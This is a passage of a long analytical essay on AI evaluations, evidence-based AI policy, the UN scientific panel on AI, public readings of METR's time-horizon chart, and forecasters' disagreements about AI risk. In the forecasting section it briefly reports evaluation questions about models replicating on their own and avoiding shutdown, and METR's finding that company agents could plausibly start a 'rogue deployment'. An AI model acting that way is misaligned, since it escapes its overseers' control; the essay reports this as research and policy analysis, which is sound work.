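In *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce more evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as evidence, so the state could act before people are hurt. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, and setting up a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

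In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that if "evidence-based" policy means demanding strong proof before any regulation, governments can neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies have an extra advantage, because they hold much of the evidence and can choose what to release. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, which shows that a company can limit what is released even when it has invited the investigators in.

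The two groups agree about more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues also want laws that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such laws. Neither group wants governments to ignore research or wait for a disaster. They still disagree about how strong the evidence should be before a government takes measures more costly than collecting information.

One answer is that how much evidence an AI law needs depends on what the law would cost. Suppose a rule would cost companies $10 million and prevent $1 billion of damage if a suspected danger turned out to be real. The rule is worth having if there is more than a 1% chance that the danger is real. A ban that costs $500 million and prevents the same damage is worth having only if that chance is above 50%. An inconclusive study might therefore justify the rule but not the ban. This calculation will not settle every argument,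 because people also disagree about the size of the damage and about who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

### Could researchers build a consensus themselves?

The Safety Report collects evidence and notes where scientists already agree, but nobody has the job of helping them reach agreement. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes giving that job to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

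His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. The scientists who write its reports discuss a point until they agree, rather than voting. If they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Taking part in the editing makes it harder for a government to disown the result later. The Safety Report requires much less of governments, which also makes it easier for them to withdraw.

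Bommasani would start small, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after. The two topics he suggests are which evaluations deserve trust and how laws should set thresholds. Agreement on the first would be useful because the EU's AI Act requires developers to test models with state-of-the-art methods, and researchers have not agreed on what those are.

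He expects some researchers to object that policy is none of NeurIPS's business, and others that the field is too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first, and that people with different priorities can still agree on the need for better measurement. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding. He thinks it can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it already uses for reviewing papers, but critics of the industry may want more.

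The IPCC has two weaknesses that matter more for AI. Critics say its search for consensus leads it to play down extreme outcomes, and Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. It is also slow, with six assessment reports in 37 years, or about one every six years. If time horizons doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, they would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

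For this reason, agreement on how to judge a test would probably be more useful than agreement on what models can do. A score can be obsolete within months, but any good test needs a correct answer key and a fair harness. Researchers could agree on these standards without agreeing on whether AI is dangerous.

### The UN panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, modelled partly on the IPCC. It appointed the panel's 40 members the following February from more than 2,600 applicants. According to the UN, no country may have more than two members, and the UN cannot review or approve the panel's findings. The panel covers only non-military AI and may not prescribe policy.

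The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, so an international body can work quickly. The report represents a "broad consensus", but members need not endorse every point. The panel has two American and two Chinese members, who serve as individuals and do not speak for their governments. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other members advised the Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

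The panel's main finding about measurement is that AI's abilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. It notes that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. This supports Casper and colleagues' complaint. The panel cannot fix the problem, because its job is to analyse existing research.

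A global panel can also point out whose experience the research omits. Most evaluations are in English, and most studies of AI's effects come from rich countries. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. A claim that AI can answer everyday questions might therefore be true for people in the United States but not for people in Ethiopia.

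António Guterres called on countries in November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

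A testing regime could produce the independent results that the panel lacks, but only if developers and their governments gave the testers access. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so he will not be there to negotiate the regime. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, which would give negotiators about six months to use it before his deadline.

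## What does the public learn from evaluations?

Few people will read a UN panel's report or one of METR's technical posts. Most hear about test results from journalists, investors and newsletter writers, or ignore the results and judge AI by the chatbot on their phone.

### From METR's chart to the news

A 2026 MIT Technology Review article called METR's time-horizon chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and METR's Thomas Kwa said he expected publicity to strip out the caveats.

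*How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), The Star's reprint of a long New York Times article from April, only partly supports Kwa. The reporter spent an afternoon at METR's office and reported that the tasks cover only programming and AI research. The article also mentions Witkin's critique and the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. But it says the chart shows the length of task that AI can complete "reliably", when a time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. It also gives no margin of error, although METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

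The reporter also wrote that METR's follow-up trial had found a speed-up of probably about 20%. METR thought AI was now making programmers faster but considered the trial's estimates unreliable.

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital extended the trend further in its essay *2026*, projecting that agents could "work reliably" on tasks that take a human expert a year by 2034, and on tasks that take a century by 2037. A century of work is thousands of times longer than any task METR had used. Kwa, writing for METR (2026), warned against this kind of speculation. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. He also pointed to a well-known forecasting model in which changing one assumption about how the trend will bend can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from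 2028 to 2050.

Some retellings were wrong. AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a digest entry with the same title as the magazine's article, says that people misread the graph, but then wrongly describes it as a bar chart of hacking and "autonomous replication" tasks. Derek Thompson, a popular writer, did better by talking to METR's staff and listing myths about the chart, but he put the full analysis behind a paywall.

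The second MIT Technology Review article covered METR's November update, and shorter accounts soon followed. Newsroom America and Faisal both put the models' progress and their weakness at judgement in the headline. Faisal added that METR had estimated most of the human times in the new set and had only a few judgement tasks. The shorter accounts may have kept these caveats because they were newsworthy in themselves. Kinniment and colleagues had also put the difficulty of measurement in the title of their report, where journalists were likely to see it.

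Both accounts omit the 50% success rate. Both also say that the original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, although METR's original figure was about seven. This error makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like almost no change, when it means that progress is nearly twice as fast as METR originally reported.

Simplifying can also make AI look worse than it is. The summary line of Faisal's article says that no model "cleared the bar" on judgement-heavy work. Further down, the article reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, every model was "clearly below the bar" on that task.

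Headlines about new models sometimes feature a company's slogan instead of a test result, as in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Readers can't check that slogan the way they could, at least in principle, check a score.

### What people think AI can do

Most polls about AI ask how people feel about it. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* is more useful here because it asked how capable AI is "now" at ten activities, "compared to people who do these things professionally". These are some of the answers, with the "much" and "somewhat" responses combined:

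| Activity | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

These answers are hard to mark right or wrong because the activities in the list are about as broad as the benchmark names that Kearns distrusts. On software, respondents split almost evenly, and the evidence is also divided. Leading models complete long, well-specified programming tasks but do much worse on the jobs that OpenAI's own researchers give them. On scientific research, the new mathematical proofs could support an answer of "better", while Epoch AI's finding that models could not match a recent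 human training method could support "worse".

Questions about jobs are a little more concrete. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,126 US adult citizens from its online panel. Among those who worked, 70% said that AI definitely or probably could not do their own job as well as they could, but only 56% said this of most other people's jobs. The share answering "definitely" was 49% for their own job and 23% for most other people's. Workers know the awkward parts of their own jobs, which tests such as GDPval leave out, but they also have a reason to think themselves hard to replace. The majority is probably right on the question as YouGov asked it. High scores on set tasks do not show that a model can do a whole job.

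Wording can make a capability question almost impossible to interpret. YouGov asked whether AI can currently "think better or worse" than various people. For the average person, 33% said better and 29% said worse, a margin of 4 points. The margin was 2 points for the average computer programmer and 1 point for the average college professor. If respondents had been comparing abilities, AI's lead should have shrunk far more between the average person and the professor. Many were perhaps answering whether a machine thinks at all.

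The research firm Public First found that Americans thought AI models were best at maths and weakest at sounding sympathetic, and took this as a sign that people were unsure of the models' strengths. The belief about maths now looks sound. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped to solve open problems. But the public may not have learned this from evaluations. People have long associated computers with arithmetic, so they could have believed the same when language models were bad at maths.

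On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked about problems that the best human mathematicians can't solve. AI had already solved some, so the question asked people to predict something that had already happened. A "yes" could have come from someone who had read about the proofs or someone guessing about 2040. Asking whether AI had already solved such problems would have shown how many people knew that it had.

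### Capability, trust and worry

Pollsters have much better data on how worried people are about AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive responses in all of them, though the size of each group varied with the wording, since many people choose a middle answer when they can.

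None of this shows what people believe AI can do. Someone may worry because AI seems too capable or because companies are using it for work it does badly. Trust in AI is also different from belief about what it can do. In a February poll (YouGov, 2026), 58% of Americans said they had little or no trust in AI. In the June survey, 65% said they definitely would not let AI fly their plane without human oversight, though some of them may well think it could. A business owner might believe that a model can close the monthly books and still want an accountant to sign them.

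People who use AI more often also tend to trust it more. Among people who use AI tools at least daily, 52% would let AI negotiate a major purchase for them without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use them. The poll cannot show whether using AI made people trust it or whether people who already trusted AI chose to use it.

### Why people rely on their own experience

Watching a chatbot get something wrong gives a person more direct evidence than a company's benchmark score does. But people's experience of AI differs. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half did not use chatbots, although 96% had heard at least a little about AI. When asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, while 8% named robots or science fiction.

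Even people who use chatbots may not have used the models in the news. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it offered the model first to selected organisations and then on paid ChatGPT plans. Someone on the free plan who read about its scores and went to try it would have been using a different model.

Two people could each try "GPT-6" and honestly report opposite experiences because they used different models. On the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and GPT-6 Luna was right 74.8% of the time. If mistakes were independent, someone who asked ten such questions would have a 20% chance of seeing at least one mistake from Astra and a 95% chance of seeing at least one from Luna.

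### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form a general opinion of a model from a few of its answers. They asked participants recruited online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

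For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change it. Its predictions were fairly good (an AUROC of 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5), so people generalise in regular ways. They were more likely to revise their view after a wrong answer (a predicted 46% chance) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour does little to raise people's confidence in a model's chemistry, but a wrong answer lowers it.

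When a person fails an easy question, it is sensible to expect them to fail others. A chemist who doesn't know what colour red and yellow make is probably not a good chemist. This inference is less sensible with current models. Kelly and colleagues found that the top models' failures on easy questions hardly predicted failures on closely related ones. Their study tested models, not people's beliefs, but it suggests that the habit Vafa and colleagues found would now often mislead people.

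Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user notices and gives it only arithmetic problems. All its answers are right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. A third of its answers are wrong, even though it can do more than the first model.

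To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them by how well people's estimated beliefs matched the models' answers. The score for one question is:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A larger α represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when confident that it is right. After rescaling so that 1 is the maximum, these are some of the scores:

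| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked last of the eight models for the most cautious users, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. I would put little weight on the ranking, though, because the scores differ by at most 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions.

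The level of the scores matters more. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 means people gave the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. People overestimated the weak models as well as GPT-4 on the questions they got wrong.

All eight models are long obsolete, and people have had more than two years to get used to chatbots. Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change with experience and recommended collecting new examples over time.

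### Would a better presentation help?

Researchers have suggested many ways to present results but have done little to test which ones readers understand. Nguyen and Fithian want people to read time horizons with diagnostic plots, which show where the measure fits a model's results badly. Kwa says METR kept to a simple curve partly to make its methods easy to understand. Both aims are reasonable, but a plot that helps a statistician may not help a newspaper reader. Vafa and colleagues thought that interfaces showing people where a model does well might improve their judgement, but left that for future research.

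What readers learn from GPT-5's result could depend a lot on how it is reported. A journalist could report that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or add that the true figure might be half or double that. A third option would be to report that, of the tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. All three reports would be accurate, but readers would learn only from the third that trying again often won't help. A few examples from each group would also give readers some idea of what to expect, but vivid ones might lead them to generalise too far, as people did from single answers in the 2024 study.

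An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers could show each version to a random group of readers, then describe 20 new tasks and ask which ones the model would complete. They would already have run the model on those tasks, so they could score every prediction. They could ask about trust and worry separately, and repeat the test a week later to see whether readers remembered the range. Vafa and colleagues paid each participant $2.50 for about 12 minutes. At that rate, a thousand readers would cost $2,500, roughly what METR would pay for one person's attempt at a week-long task.

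## Do opponents move closer when they accept the same results?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid 22 people who disagreed about the dangers of AI to spend eight weeks working out why. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

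Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10%.

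The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarise that person's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

The discussions may not have caused even that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because in a final survey each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

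### The test result that would help most

The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for events by 2030 that might change people's minds. FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluation group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

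However, each group expected to learn most from whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change.

Rosenberg and colleagues explain the effect of the METR question using a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

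| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. The study combines these by taking the geometric mean of the odds:

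√(0.15/0.85 × 0.315/0.685) ≈ 0.285

Odds of 0.285 correspond to a probability of about 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points because they use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which falls by 5.35%. By either method, the best question available would narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about one point.

Finding the abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Not finding them would bring the two closer, but 85% of the gap would remain.

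The reason is partly mathematical, because people with consistent beliefs can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction, or they would already have moved. If we weight Yael's two possible estimates using Yael's own probability of 31.5%, they average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. Similarly, sceptics at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1%. A surprising result could still matter a great deal. If evaluators found the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but that sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.

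People on the same side also disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Some concerned participants said it would make them less worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch the danger in time. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely have the abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", but this does not settle whether they could survive "in the wild".

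Most questions about ordinary capabilities were even less useful. The concerned group gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave 20%. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe would be 20% if AI did so and about 24% if it did not, while the sceptics' would be 0.12% and about 0.10%. The mathematical results of 2026 would therefore have done little to settle their argument.

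The 22 hand-picked participants predicted how they would react to hypothetical news, one event at a time. Several real surprises in a row might change their minds more than they predicted.

### Have forecasters converged since?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks some of the predictions from the earlier tournament, held in 2022. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, so the results so far give neither group much reason to defer to the other. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

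FRI now surveys a larger panel about once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel has twice forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average answers of people who took part both times:

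| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. We would expect this if people who follow the test results closely drew similar conclusions from them, but we can't tell from the survey whether the results caused these changes. The scale measures only how much people expect AI to matter, so two people could both answer 8 and still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

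### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two widely read publications made opposite forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a future in which companies automate AI research and soon build superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did.

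That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. In November, Carlini and authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might beat the best human experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, and that AI might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

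Both sides accepted that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations. They also accepted that evaluations often miss alignment failures. Both supported independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

The two sides disagreed about what high benchmark scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks are poor measures of what they are meant to test, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors also see a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They treat some tests, including METR's HCAST tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans ranged from 2030 to 2035.

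The joint forecast about benchmarks has held up well so far, because GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's preferred settings in September 2026. Both sides' forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 looks worse, because AI was already solving major mathematical problems in 2026. People may argue about whether it did so independently, but the example shows that opponents can agree on a forecast and both be wrong.

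Each side has found support for its view in the results of 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress was roughly 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The group admitted some wrong predictions, including one that China would consolidate its AI projects. Kapoor was not surprised in November when models did poorly on METR's tests of judgement. Both reactions are reasonable, because the two views predict nearly the same results for the next few years, and those results will seem to support both.

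The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that society should not prepare for risks that are too far off. None of the six is about what current models can do.

### Forecasts that changed in 2026

Test results change people's forecasts, sometimes very quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours.

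Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That was half of Cotra's forecast, but more than half of the doublings needed to reach it had already happened, with ten months left. She noted that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In March, Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November estimate of about a working week suggests that the January forecast was too low, though the March one may have been too high.

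Similarly, the experts FRI surveyed that spring gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Between April and November 2025, its forecasters pushed back their dates for the most powerful AI by two to four years. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. An AI counts as an Automated Coder when its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

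By mid-2026, the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons as the basis for this forecast. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The authors now give most weight to "coding uplift", or how many times faster programmers work with AI. In their simple model, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, which gives the waiting time T:

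T = D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Here U is the current uplift, A is the uplift of an Automated Coder and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for U, 20 for A and five months for D, so T is about 21 months. Changing only U gives a wide range:

| Current uplift | Basis | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Higher estimate from METR's latest programmer trial | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
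| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 months |

METR thinks its trial understated the effect, and the AI Futures Project suspects that Anthropic's staff overstate it. Kokotajlo also relied on another researcher's private estimate. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that uplift is harder to measure than time horizons. It now relies on evidence that bears more directly on its question but is much harder for outsiders to check.

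Even the group's own members still make different forecasts after seeing the new evidence. In an account published by the AI Futures Project, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors attributes much of their disagreement to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that current progress in coding agents points to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while the co-author feels that it will take longer.

How much people change their minds also depends on whom they already trusted. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before led many people to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly because he had already believed company insiders. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

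All these people already took rapid progress seriously. Their revisions show that test results can change people's forecasts of when something will happen, but not that such results can persuade a committed sceptic to share the same fears.

### The mathematicians' objection

In mathematics, AI's critics accepted its new abilities but kept objecting to it. In June 2026, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) called for action on the challenges AI poses for research. It told policymakers, "Don't believe the hype," and warned that technology companies had a commercial reason to overstate their products' abilities, as The Next Web reported.

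According to Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics by September. A week later, 25 Fields medallists published their own declaration. One of them, Peter Scholze, had also endorsed the Leiden declaration. The medallists stated plainly that language models could now solve major open problems in many fields, but argued that the companies' push to solve them as a benchmark was harming mathematics.

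In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because a solution usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught to students. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, often without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. Benchmark scores can't address this objection, because the medallists already accept that the models solve the problems.

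More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but some mathematicians disagreed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains replies by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan. Both agree that mathematics is about understanding. Nguyen argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand, and that a formally checked machine proof is one more useful tool. Doğan thinks it strange to blame AI for producing results when universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for publishing them.

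Part of this dispute is testable. Researchers could give some graduate students an AI's proof and others a human proof of the same theorem, then see how well each group applied the proof's ideas to a new problem. If the students learned equally well from both, the medallists would have less reason to fear that understanding will be lost. But the experiment could not measure how much a true theorem is worth if nobody understands why it is true.

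Here too, people once had to forecast what AI would be able to do. In late 2025, the median expert on FRI's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. About a year later, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems.

### Missing facts or different expectations?

One explanation for lasting disagreement is that current tests don't establish the facts that would settle it. The sceptics in FRI's study gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor think real-world bottlenecks will prevent self-improving AI from leading to superintelligence, but admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve such self-improvement. METR's assessment of Anthropic bears directly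 on this question, but its redactions prevent both sides from examining the evidence properly.

Better tests would therefore help with disputes about the pace of AI research. But METR (2025) had already warned that people disagreed sharply about what measurements of AI's research ability would imply.

The other explanation is that the two sides have different expectations and values, which no test of a current model can address. FRI's study strongly supports this. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Although the groups agreed almost completely about what AI would be able to do, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

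The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected it in 2045 and the sceptics in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

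People's values can affect how much such a gap matters. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. That sceptic could support the same law as Yael without agreeing with Yael's forecast. By contrast, Nguyen and the medallists agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether mathematicians should welcome it.

The evidence so far suggests that the dispute about catastrophe comes mostly from different expectations, while missing facts matter more in the dispute about how fast AI can improve itself. Kokotajlo, Kapoor and their co-authors said in their common-ground statement that they were working on measures that would show early which of their two futures was coming. For example, Kokotajlo and Kapoor could agree now on how much AI would have to speed up AI research by the end of 2027 for Kapoor to revise his view, and how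 small the speed-up would have to be for Kokotajlo to revise his.
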